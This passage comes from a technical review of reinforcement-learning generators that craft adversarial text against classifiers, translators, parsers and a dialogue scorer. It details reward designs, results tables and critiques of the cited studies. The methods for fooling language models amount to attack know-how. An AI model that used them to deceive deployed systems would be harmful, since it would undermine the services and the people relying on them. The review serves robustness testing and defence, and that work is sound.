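$$J_{rl} = -\sum_j \big(r(y') - r(\hat{y})\big) \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid \hat{y}_{<j}, h),$$

where $y'$ is the sample, $\hat{y}$ the greedy output and $h$ the encoded original. The logarithm should contain the sample, as it does in Rennie and colleagues' derivation. With the greedy output there instead, a sample that beats the greedy output makes the *greedy* output more likely. In the two-rewrite example, drawing B would change $z_B$ by $0.50 \times (-0.2) = -0.10$, and training would move towards the worse rewrite.

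This is probably a misprint, since the description in words is correct and the printed loss seems unlikely to have produced the reported results. Anyone who reimplements the method should still take the formula from Rennie and colleagues.

### A reward with two learned parts

The whole reward for a rewrite $x'$ of an original $x$ with correct label $l$ is

$$R(x,x') = 1 \cdot \big(1 - P_l(x')\big) + 0.5\, S(x,x') + 0.25\, L(x,x'),$$

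where $P_l$ is the victim's probability for the correct label, $S$ a score for similar meaning and $L$ a score for similar spelling. Vijayaraghavan and Roy chose the weights on held-out data. $L$ acts as a charge on perturbation size, because every edit lowers it. Like Wong's, this reward is a weighted sum with no fluency score.

The meaning score comes from a neural network, an idea Vijayaraghavan and Roy took from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Measures that count shared words are unreliable for paraphrases. For example, "what is the distance between Sun and Earth" and "how many miles is it from Earth to Sun" share few words. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained a network to tell paraphrases from other sentence pairs and rewarded the generator according to that network's score. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's version takes characters as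 input so that it can handle misspelled words.

The spelling score is also a trained network, even though an exact measure exists. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. But it treats all edits alike, so "Bill" is four edits from "William" and only one from "Bull". Vijayaraghavan and Roy wanted well-known nicknames, abbreviations and variant spellings to count as small changes, so they included such pairs in the training data along with artificially corrupted text.

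They copied the design from Moon, Neves and Carvalho (2018), in *Zeroshot Multimodal Named Entity Disambiguation for Noisy Social Media Posts*, who had to match the names in Snapchat captions to entries in a database. Their network, Deep Levenshtein, turns each string $a$ into a vector $c(a)$. Training fits

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(c(a), c(b)) + 1\big)$$

to a similarity between 0 and 1 based on the edit distance between $a$ and $b$, over millions of pairs that Moon and colleagues made by corrupting strings.

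The only reason to learn the distance is to handle nicknames and variant spellings. For ordinary corrupted text, the network only approximates a count that a short program can compute exactly. A policy gradient doesn't need a differentiable reward, so the exact count could serve as the reward. Unlike the exact count, a learned score also has errors that a generator may exploit. Vijayaraghavan and Roy don't compare the two, so it isn't clear whether the network was worth using.

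The summed reward can still be higher for an unrelated text than for a plain copy. Suppose the victim gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. A plain copy then receives $0.05 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.80$, while an unrelated text that lowers the probability to 0.01 receives 0.99, even if both similarity scores are zero. But a light rewrite that lowers the probability to 0.30 and keeps both similarities at 0.9 receives 1.375. Wong's generator could not practically reach such rewrites, whereas a pretrained paraphraser produces them from the first update. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy set the misclassification weight close to 1 and the other two close to 0, the output drifted away from the original only slowly and not completely, which they attribute to the pretraining.

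### What reinforcement learning added

Vijayaraghavan and Roy attacked a word-based network that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and a character-based network that sorts AG's News items into four topics. The character-based network was 89.11% accurate before the attack. They trained the generator on texts that neither network had been trained on. They report the relative drop in accuracy, from which the remaining accuracy can be calculated.

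| Attack | IMDB, drop | IMDB, accuracy left | AG's News, drop | AG's News, accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random change to one word | 2.46% | 87.7% | 9.64% | 80.5% |
| Translation to German and back | 25.38% | 67.1% | 22.45% | 69.1% |
| AEG without reinforcement learning | 38.05% | 55.7% | 33.58% | 59.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 68.73% | 28.1% | 65.80% | 30.5% |
| AEG | 79.43% | 18.5% | 72.16% | 24.8% |

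DeepWordBug is a search method that scores the importance of each word and misspells the important ones. The pretrained AEG does much less damage than DeepWordBug, but after reinforcement learning it does more on both datasets. The architecture matters less than reinforcement learning, since the drop in accuracy on IMDB was still 73.5% with a decoder that writes only characters and 71.45% without the hint about which words to alter.

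A fall in accuracy counts every text that fools the victim, including any whose correct label has changed. To check for this, Vijayaraghavan and Roy showed 100 successful rewrites to three workers each. The workers' labels matched the original label 94.6% of the time, and their average similarity rating was 1.916 on a scale from 0 (very different) to 3 (very similar). That is just under two-thirds of the maximum, so it seems generous to call the rewrites semantics-preserving, as Vijayaraghavan and Roy do. The evidence that the labels stayed the same is better, although the workers also saw the original text, which may have helped them guess the meaning of a garbled review. The table also gives only one figure for each setting, so we can't tell how much the results owe to chance, and later work on paraphrasers found large differences between training runs.

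### Why learning is slow

Pretraining addresses one cause of slow learning, the rarity of good rewrites. Another cause is the noise from giving every token the same final reward. If one misspelling in a 200-token review fools the classifier, the other 199 tokens each add noise to the update. In the simplest case, where those tokens have no effect on the reward, their contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of the noise then grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the useful signal from the misspelling stays the same size. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples, and each sample requires a query. Li, Jiang and colleagues warn that such a sparse reward can make a paraphraser's output much worse. Like Li, Monroe and colleagues with their chatbot, they score completions of each unfinished sentence, which takes still more samples.

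When success is rare, most samples contain no information about how to succeed. Suppose that the reward is 1 for fooling the victim and 0 otherwise, and that 1% of samples succeed. A batch of ten then has no success with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens to such a batch in a common modern method, which draws $G$ samples for one prompt and computes each sample's advantage as

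$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every sample fails, every $r_i$ is 0, so $\bar{r}$ is 0 and so is every advantage. The batch contributes exactly nothing to the reward's gradient. At a success rate of 1%, nine batches in ten are wasted in this way. A running average of past rewards as the baseline would not help much. It would push the generator slightly away from each failed sample without indicating a better direction.

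Access to the victim model's scores eases the problem. AEG's reward includes the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label, so the reward varies even among failed attacks. A constraint gate makes the problem worse, because a rewrite that fools the victim but narrowly misses the similarity threshold also receives a reward of 0.

The generator's own probabilities also determine which rewrites it tries. If it gives a useful token a probability of one in 10,000 at some position, it will try that token there about once in 10,000 rewrites. Meanwhile, it keeps sampling tokens that are already likely, and each one that receives a positive reward becomes more likely unless a baseline offsets this.

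### The dispute over translation

Researchers studied this effect most closely in machine translation, where reinforcement learning fine-tunes a translation model on the quality of its output. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) described the training as unstable but reported a record result for Chinese to English. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) questioned whether such gains came from the reward at all.

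Choshen and colleagues first simulated a single word choice. The model was a softmax over 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real pretrained translator. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. This task is easier than real translation because the reward is immediate and free of noise. They also used a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value, because smaller rates produced no improvement.

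Even so, REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that token started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose in a million steps, roughly the estimated length of a real training run. In a real translator, when the first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

The shape of the distribution did change quickly. Probability moved to the tokens that were already most likely, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. It occurs even if every token earns the same reward. The two-rewrite example shows why. Suppose both rewrites earn 1, with no baseline. Drawing A raises $z_A$ by 0.2, and drawing B lowers it by 0.8. A comes up 80% of the time, so the average change is zero, as it should be. But most draws still raise $z_A$, and with thousands of possible tokens, most of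 the rare ones never come up, so their offsetting updates never happen.

Choshen and colleagues then fine-tuned a German–English translator and measured its quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Rewarding the translator for BLEU raised the score from 30.31 to 30.73. Giving every translation a reward of 1, whatever its quality, raised it to 30.72. The translator stopped learning altogether when they subtracted a baseline that made the average reward zero, although a baseline should help if the gains come from the reward. They concluded that the gains might come largely from peakiness, and that reinforcement learning probably helps only where the pretrained model is already nearly right.

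Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, thought the test had given the reward too little to teach. Choshen and colleagues' translator had already learned from the same body of text during pretraining. Kiegeland and Kreutzer ran one experiment of that kind, with pretraining and reinforcement learning both on a collection called IWSLT14. In another, they pretrained on WMT15, a different collection, so that reinforcement learning on IWSLT14 meant adapting to unfamiliar text. They repeated each reinforcement learning run three times. These are the average BLEU scores:

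| Training | Same collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on human translations | | 29.38 |

On familiar text, all the gains were small, so a constant reward could easily look just as good. On the new collection, the BLEU reward and the baseline both made a clear difference, while the constant reward brought no improvement. The constant reward also made the distribution more peaked than the BLEU reward did, so peakiness cannot explain the improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that reference tokens could climb from the lowest ranks, especially with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely.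 However, a higher temperature did not always produce better translations. On the new collection, the highest temperature they tried gave a score of 21.58 and the lowest gave 23.82.

Minimum risk training, the surprising winner, draws several outputs, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and raises the average reward under the rescaled probabilities. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this does not maximise the expected reward. In their counterexample, the best parameter value is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. However, rescaling has much the same effect as a baseline, since one output's rescaled probability can rise only if another's falls, and in practice this seems to have mattered more than the bias.

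The reply answers the claim that the reward does not matter, but much of the original criticism still holds. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that all the methods they tested would fail from a random start, because no sample would earn a reward. The best method recovered only about three-quarters of the gain from supervised training.

Test generation resembles the experiment with the new collection. Paraphrase data contain nothing about a particular victim model's weaknesses, so the generator can learn a lot from the reward. AEG's large gain from reinforcement learning is consistent with this. The simulation still suggests that the generator will mostly learn to use edits that were already fairly probable before reinforcement learning.

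### Learning from text the generator did not write

Policy gradients can use only the generator's own samples. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, adapted a method from robotics that can also learn from existing text. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the reward to expect after adding token $a$ to the unfinished text $s$, and includes a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random. The best policy then has the form

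$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)\big), \qquad V^*(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q^*(s,a').$$

This is a softmax, so the scores a language model already computes for each token can serve as its Q-values without changing the architecture.

A token's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the value $V^*$ of the longer text it creates. (This leaves out discounting, which shrinks later rewards.) Taking logarithms therefore gives $\log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$. If we add this up from position $t$ to the end of the text, the intermediate values cancel, and only the final reward $r_T$ is left:

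$$V^*(s_t) = r_T - \sum_{l=t}^{T} \log \pi^*(a_l \mid s_l).$$

Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, along with the difference for single steps, so the final reward directly affects every position. The equation has to hold for any text, so the generator can learn from human sentences as well as its own samples. In the two-rewrite example, it can learn from B if someone supplies it, without having to draw it first. The target probability of B is $e^{0.55 - V^*} \approx 0.62$, where $V^* = \log(e^{0.05} + e^{0.55}) \approx 1.02$. Multiplying both rewards by ten would raise this target to 99%, so the scale of the reward controls how varied the generator's outputs remain.

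Guo and colleagues tested the method on a universal attack against an entailment classifier, which predicts whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The generator received no premise as input and had to produce a hypothesis that the classifier would label as following from every premise. Its reward combined the classifier's entailment score with terms for fluency and against repetition. The existing text came from the hypotheses in MultiNLI, a public dataset. For comparison, Guo and colleagues pretrained a second generator on the same hypotheses, then continued training it with a mixture of supervised and policy-gradient updates.

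The classifier accepted soft Q-learning's example, "the person saint-pierre-et-saint-paul is saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", for 97.40% of the test premises. The policy-gradient generator reached 90.48% with "it 's .". Its output had collapsed to a few sentences, and loosening the sampling did not restore variety. Soft Q-learning did better at every level of diversity compared.

However, neither sentence is a convincing adversarial example. The first states that something is itself, which is true whatever the premise, so the classifier may be right to accept it. The second has no content to judge. The experiment is better evidence about training than about the classifier's weaknesses.

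On a separate task, writing short texts from structured data, a policy gradient and soft Q-learning were each trained from a random start. The policy gradient scored 0 BLEU and soft Q-learning scored 41.70, close to the 41.75 of ordinary supervised training. The comparison is somewhat unequal because soft Q-learning also learned from the human texts and the policy gradient did not. Guo and colleagues also report that models with ordinary pretraining are harder to fine-tune with soft Q-learning, perhaps because their scores were not trained as Q-values. This limits the method's appeal now that most generators start as pretrained language models.

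### Whether training adds anything new

Choshen and colleagues' suspicion has returned in a different form with large language models. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on outputs that were already plausible under the model, without introducing new behaviour. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so training that raises its pass@1 on that problem from 2% to 50% hardly changes its pass@256.

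*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern, and often a worse one, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but their base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that one base model solved in a school-mathematics set, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success.

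*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but the study also found that longer training added a modest real gain in reasoning. In *What Broke & Why*, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall amounts to one problem in thirty, which is weak evidence by itself but consistent with the first study's result on the 29 problems.

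There is also evidence that training can add to what a model can do. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *KARL* (2026) reports that two attempts by the trained model beat sixteen by the original on tasks that involve searching for information in several steps.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests a reason for the disagreement similar to Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. Sharpening appeared when the model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, while reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Sharpening therefore looks like the usual result of short training on familiar material, rather than something reinforcement learning always causes. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) still describes the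 question as actively debated and notes that nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and coding.

For a test generator, the equivalent of pass@k is the share of original texts for which at least one of $k$ rewrites fools the victim model. If training only sharpens the pretrained paraphraser's distribution, a tester could find the same failures by drawing many samples from that paraphraser and discarding the rewrites that don't work. Training would then reduce the number of queries needed, which may well be worthwhile, but it could also lose some of the rarer failures. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's comparison cannot settle this, because it doesn't include the pretrained generator with many attempts per review. Even that comparison would not fully measure variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns that a better pass@k does not prove that a model has kept the range of answers it started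 with.

Training on outside examples seems to extend what a model can produce more reliably. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve. Cai and colleagues used a teacher for only 20 problems in each of three rounds, choosing problems at the edge of the model's ability or just beyond it. They trained the model on the teacher's solutions, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. AEG's misspelled training pairs probably had a similar effect, because a generator that has seen only clean paraphrases would hardly ever produce "gud".

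## Rewards for translation, parsing and dialogue, 2019 to 2021

A film-review classifier chooses between only two labels, so a light rewrite of the review usually leaves the correct label unchanged, but almost every change to a translation model's input requires a different output. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an earlier attack, which changed "Two man are playing on the street corner" to "Two man are playing frisbee in the park". The German translation correctly changed too, but a reward that compared the new translation with the old one would count this as a success.

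Parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, are even more sensitive to small changes in the input. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, point out that replacing "am" with "fire" in "I am a writer" changes the correct parse, and that the new sentence has no annotated parse.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a test for translation attacks. Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1, and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ the share of its similarity to the human translation that the output loses. An attack succeeds if

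$$s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1,$$

which means that the output has lost more than the source has. This depends on similarity scores that may not match human judgement. Still, it showed that many attacks did less than they seemed to. When Michel and colleagues let a gradient-based search replace French words freely, it averaged just under 1 against one translator. Of the three kinds of edit they tried, only swapping letters inside words passed consistently.

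### Editing a sentence before translation

Zou and colleagues trained an agent that reads the source sentence from left to right and decides whether to replace each token. The replacement comes from a list of up to 12 tokens whose vectors in the victim model are close to the original token's. During training the agent picks from the list at random, and after training it picks the nearest one. They call the method model-agnostic, but building the lists requires the victim's word vectors, which access to its scores alone does not provide.

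A second network, the discriminator, reads the partly edited source next to the human translation of the original and estimates the probability that they match. If it accepts the pair, that probability is the survival reward $r_s$. If it rejects the pair, the sentence earns nothing from then on. For a batch of $N$ sentences with $n$ tokens each, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the episode is terminated} \\ \frac{1}{N}\sum a\, r_s & \text{if it survives and } t < n \\ \frac{1}{N}\sum (a\, r_s + b\, r_d) & \text{if it survives and } t = n \end{cases}$$

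with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 10$. The final reward $r_d$ is the relative loss of translation quality,

$$r_d = \frac{\text{BLEU}(y) - \text{BLEU}(y')}{\text{BLEU}(y)},$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the victim's translations before and after the edits, both scored against the original human translations.

The episode ends early only if the discriminator rejects all 50 sentences in the batch. Zou and colleagues chose this lenient rule because the discriminator can be so strong early on that it would otherwise end every episode before the agent had explored much. Li, Monroe and colleagues had run into a similar problem with their chatbot.

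The agent and the discriminator take turns training. Half of the discriminator's training batch consists of sentences edited by the current agent, all labelled as mismatches. Training ends when the discriminator's accuracy has not exceeded 52%, hardly better than guessing, for 15 rounds.

This labelling is weak because a harmless edit gets the same label as one that reverses the meaning, so the discriminator learns to recognise the agent's edits rather than changes in meaning. The discriminator may still protect the meaning in practice, because it is given the human translation, and a changed number or name should be one of the easier edits to recognise.

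### What the survival reward does for credit

With a single final reward, every decision in a sentence gets the same credit. Zou and colleagues use an actor-critic method, in which one part of the agent (the actor) makes the decisions and another (the critic) predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of the decision at token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \big(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}\big) + \gamma^k\, V_{t+k} - V_t,$$

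where $V_t$ is the critic's prediction at token $t$, $k$ is the number of steps whose rewards are counted, and $\gamma = 0.99$ slightly discounts later rewards. The critic therefore supplies a separate baseline for each position.

If the discriminator rejects a 20-token sentence because of an edit at token 12, the edit gets no credit for the rewards at tokens 1 to 11, because its advantage counts only rewards from its own position onwards. The program also masks the decisions after token 12, so they are not penalized. Earlier decisions can still be penalized, because their advantages also count the lost rewards. The training algorithm restricts how far back this effect can spread by limiting the number of steps per update and using the critic's prediction for the rest.

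But the survival reward only helps the agent learn which edits look suspicious. The agent is still rewarded for reducing translation quality only once, at the end, so if it changed five tokens and one of them ruined the translation, the reward does not identify which. Averaging over the batch makes the rewards steadier but makes it even harder to credit the right edit, because one ruined translation contributes only a fiftieth of the final reward, and edits in the other 49 sentences also get credit for it.

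The design also penalizes early edits more than late ones. Suppose an edit lowers the discriminator's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 for the rest of a 20-token sentence. At token 11, the edit reduces the reward by $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ at each of ten steps, or 1.5 in total, so it increases the total reward only if BLEU falls by more than 15%. At the last token, the same edit reduces the reward by only 0.15, so a BLEU drop of more than 1.5% is enough. Zou and colleagues did not train an agent without the survival reward, so we don't know how much it helped.

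### Results on three language pairs

Zou and colleagues attacked two translation models, the recurrent network RNN-search and the newer Transformer. For comparison, they also ran a gradient-based search that changed 20% or more of the tokens. People rated from 0 to 5 how well the altered source text kept the original meaning.

| Translation | Victim | BLEU before | After agent | After search (20%) | Meaning, agent | Meaning, search |
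|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Transformer, whole words | 41.16 | 33.72 | 33.46 | 3.73 | 3.23 |
| Chinese–English | Transformer, word pieces | 44.06 | 35.48 | 35.52 | 3.79 | 3.88 |
| Chinese–English | RNN-search | 40.90 | 31.58 | 32.94 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| English–German | Transformer | 29.05 | 19.29 | 18.29 | 3.79 | 3.69 |
| English–German | RNN-search | 25.35 | 21.27 | 19.42 | 3.95 | 3.81 |
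| English–French | Transformer | 34.70 | 21.33 | 23.01 | 3.78 | 3.74 |
| English–French | RNN-search | 32.60 | 22.30 | 22.70 | 3.87 | 3.80 |

The agent did more damage than the search in four of the seven cases and kept the meaning better in six, mostly by small margins. Its main advantage is that, after about 30 hours of training on one graphics card, it can attack new sentences much faster than the search, without human translations or gradients.

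On the rating scale, 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal, and 3 means that the key information is the same but details differ. The averages are just below 4, so some of the altered sentences probably changed in meaning, and part of the drop in BLEU is therefore not due to errors by the victim model.

Some of the errors are clearly real. In one Chinese sentence about an election, the agent wrote the "fifth" republic and the "seventh" president with Arabic digits and replaced one measure word for people with another. In the Transformer's translation, voters were electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France". The gradient search changed 16 candidates to 6 and the president to a foreign minister in the same sentence, and the translation accurately reflected both changes.

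Zou and colleagues also divided the relative loss of BLEU by the share of the source text that had changed. A ratio above 1 is equivalent to passing Michel and colleagues' test. The agent scored between 1.9 and 2.7 on English and between 0.95 and 1.06 on Chinese, where the translations lost about as much as the sources did. But random noise scored as high as 6.9, with meaning ratings of 1.1 to 2.4, because a few random changes can ruin a sentence while leaving most of its characters unchanged. Zou and colleagues therefore excluded it from the comparison.

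Agents trained against one architecture also worked against the other. In English–German, the agent trained against the Transformer lowered RNN-search's score to 17.18 BLEU, while the agent trained against RNN-search lowered it only to 21.27. For each language pair, the agent that changed more of the text did more damage to both models, whichever one it had trained against, so the transfer may reflect the amount of text changed, and the agents may have learned little that was specific to their victims.

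As a defence, Zou and colleagues tuned the Chinese–English Transformer on a mixture of its original training pairs and 1.3 million altered ones. Its score on attacked text rose from 35.48 to 40.31, while its score on clean text fell from 44.06 to 43.60.

### Two parsers as judges of a third

Han and colleagues did not try to keep the correct answer fixed. Their generator rewrites the whole sentence, and two reference parsers then supply an answer for the new version. A dependency parser assigns each word a head, the word it depends on grammatically. If reference parsers B and C choose the same heads and victim parser A chooses different ones, A is presumably wrong. The reward is

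$$R(x,x') = \alpha\big[-f(A,B) - f(A,C) + f(B,C)\big] - \beta\,\text{PPL}(x') + \gamma\,\text{BERTScore}(x,x').$$

Here $f$ compares the two parsers' trees for the rewrite $x'$. PPL is the text's perplexity under the language model GPT-2, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability, and BERTScore estimates similarity in meaning. For parsing, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 100$. Han and colleagues describe $f$ as measuring the difference between two trees, but the signs in the reward make sense only if $f$ measures similarity. Otherwise the generator would get a higher reward when the victim agreed with the references.

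Suppose $f$ counts the words in a ten-word sentence to which two parsers assign the same head. If all three parsers agree, the bracket is $-10 - 10 + 10 = -10$. If A alone gets four heads wrong, it rises to $-6 - 6 + 10 = -2$, which rewards the generator as intended. But if the sentence is so garbled that no two parsers agree on any head, the bracket rises further, to 0. The other two terms have to keep the generator from producing such sentences. BERTScore can, since a fall of 0.02 lowers the reward by 2 points. Perplexity hardly matters with such a small weight, because even a rise from 156, the average for the original text, to 1,000 would lower the reward by less than 1.

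The generator first learned to restore masked words in ordinary sentences, and then trained with REINFORCE. Han and colleagues also applied the method to part-of-speech tagging, where the victim labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They compared it with an attack that replaces words after a single gradient step. People with a background in linguistics checked 50 examples from each attack:

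| Task and attack | Fluency (1–5) | Words wrong | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, word replacement | 3.21 | 10.8% | 64% |
| Parsing, generator | 3.84 | 18.3% | 72% |
| Tagging, word replacement | 3.98 | 1.8% | 16% |
| Tagging, generator | 3.88 | 8.1% | 52% |

In one tagging example, the generator turned "Stocks kept falling" into "But stocks went falling", and the victim model labelled "But" as a proper noun. The generator outperformed word replacement on both tasks, by a much larger margin on tagging. But the victim parser's tree already differed from each reference parser's on about a third of unaltered sentences, so the generator did not cause all of the parsing errors.

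### When agreement means correctness

There is good evidence that parses of ordinary text are more accurate where parsers agree. In *Structured Training for Neural Network Transition-Based Parsing* (2015), Weiss, Alberti and colleagues used two parsers to label new training data and kept only the sentences on which both produced the same tree. The reasoning is that two parsers with different biases are unlikely to make the same mistake, because there are many ways to parse a sentence incorrectly. The two parsers agreed on only 36% of test sentences, but 97.26% of the heads in those sentences were correct. *Semi-Supervised Methods for Out-of-Domain Dependency Parsing* (2018) reports that accuracy can be 16% higher where parsers agree than for individual parsers.

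Even so, many of the agreed trees may contain an error. The sentences in Weiss and colleagues' test averaged 15 words, so if errors were independent, about a third of the trees would have at least one wrong head ($1 - 0.9726^{15} \approx 0.34$). Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower. These sentences were also easier than most, since the whole test set averaged 24 words per sentence.

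Selecting sentences by disagreement makes the problem worse for a test generator. Suppose the reference parsers B and C agree on 1,000 sentences. Parser A alone is wrong on 100 of them, and on another 50 A is right while B and C share a mistake. A third of A's apparent failures are then correct parses. The generator receives an equally high reward for both kinds, so training may lead it to more sentences on which B and C share a mistake.

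Han and colleagues' human checks suggest that the automatic scores were too high. Based on the two references combined, 89.0% of the rewritten sentences fooled the victim in parsing, and the same share did in tagging. The human checkers put the figures at 72% for parsing and 52% for tagging, and they could see the references' outputs, which may have influenced them. With 50 examples, chance could explain part of the parsing gap, but the tagging gap is too large for that.

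The paper also seems to misdescribe its combined figure, which is supposed to cover only sentences on which B and C agree. On unaltered text, A differed from B on 34.2% of sentences and from C on 35.3%, a total of 69.5 differences per hundred sentences. At the reported combined rate of 40.7%, a hundred agreed sentences would produce 81.4 differences, since each mismatch counts against both B and C. A hundred disputed sentences would produce at least 100, because A cannot match two different trees, so no mixture of the two could give 69.5. The numbers fit if the combined figure counts every sentence on which A differs from either reference, which would be a much weaker test.

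The choice of reference parsers, B and C, also affected the results. When they were two copies of the same design with different random initializations, human-rated success fell from 72% to 62% and fluency from 3.84 to 3.54. When all three parsers had the same design, the sentences were more fluent, at 4.19, but only 64% fooled the victim parser. Han and colleagues explain this by saying that such similar parsers rarely disagree, so the reward depended mostly on sentence quality.

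For the defence, Han and colleagues used the strict rule and kept only sentences on which B and C agreed and A differed. They added 2,000 of these to A's training data, with the agreed trees as the correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary text rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding natural news sentences chosen by the same rule gave 95.46%, and the difference persisted across five retrainings ($p = 0.010$). The tagger's accuracy rose from 97.55% to 97.68%.

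However, the parser became barely harder to attack. The human-rated success rate of attacks fell from 72% to 70%, a difference of one sentence in 50. Han and colleagues resampled the 50 examples and report a p-value of about $10^{-21}$ for this change, which isn't credible for such a small difference.

### Training a judge of dialogue

*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a scorer to tell human replies from machine-generated ones, as a cheap way to evaluate chatbots. The scorer is the victim model, and the attacks are meant to improve it. In each attack phase, the generator trains by policy gradient to raise the scorer's estimate that the generated replies are human. The phase ends when the scorer's accuracy drops below a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. In the defence phase, the scorer trains on the generator's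 replies until its accuracy recovers.

This set-up resembles that of Li, Monroe and colleagues, with two changes. The generator returns to its pretrained state before each attack, because a generator that has learned to win with ungrammatical replies is hard to bring back to good English. The scorer also trains on the replies of all past generators so that it does not forget earlier attacks.

Early generators found replies that worked for almost any question, a form of mode collapse. Gao and colleagues therefore combined two scores, one for sounding human and one for fitting the conversation:

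$$s = \sqrt{s_{\text{human}} \times s_{\text{fit}}}.$$

If either score is zero, the reward is zero, so a generator cannot make up for an irrelevant reply as easily as it could if the scores were added. The researchers also varied the randomness of the generator's sampling.

After about 30 rounds, the scorer's accuracy stayed above 0.75 against all past generators. Against GPT-3, which it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 0.857 when GPT-3 chose the most probable words and 0.626 when it sampled. An ordinary supervised scorer had accuracies of 0.699 and 0.460 in the same two settings. Against the most damaging adversarial generator, the figures were 0.853 and 0.518. Without the combined score and varied sampling, accuracy against that generator was 0.350, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

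### Deciding whose error it is

Zou and colleagues' reward compares the German translation of the frisbee sentence with a human translation about a street corner, so a correct output counts as a failure unless the discriminator rejects the edit first. Reference models like those of Han and colleagues would produce a new answer about frisbee, so a correct output would not count as a failure. But if the reference models all made the same mistake, a correct output would be marked wrong. Gao and colleagues avoid these errors because the generator wrote the reply, so the correct label is always "machine". That works only when the question is who wrote the text. If a machine's reply is as good as a person's, a scorer that accepts it has misjudged its authorship but perhaps not its quality.

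There are other ways to score an attack on a translation model without the human translation of the original sentence. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) translate the altered sentence with the victim model, translate the result back with a helper model, and check how much of the altered sentence survives. The frisbee sentence would come back intact. When a sentence does not survive, however, the helper may have made the error. In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) found a case in which the victim's translation was good but the helper mistranslated it.

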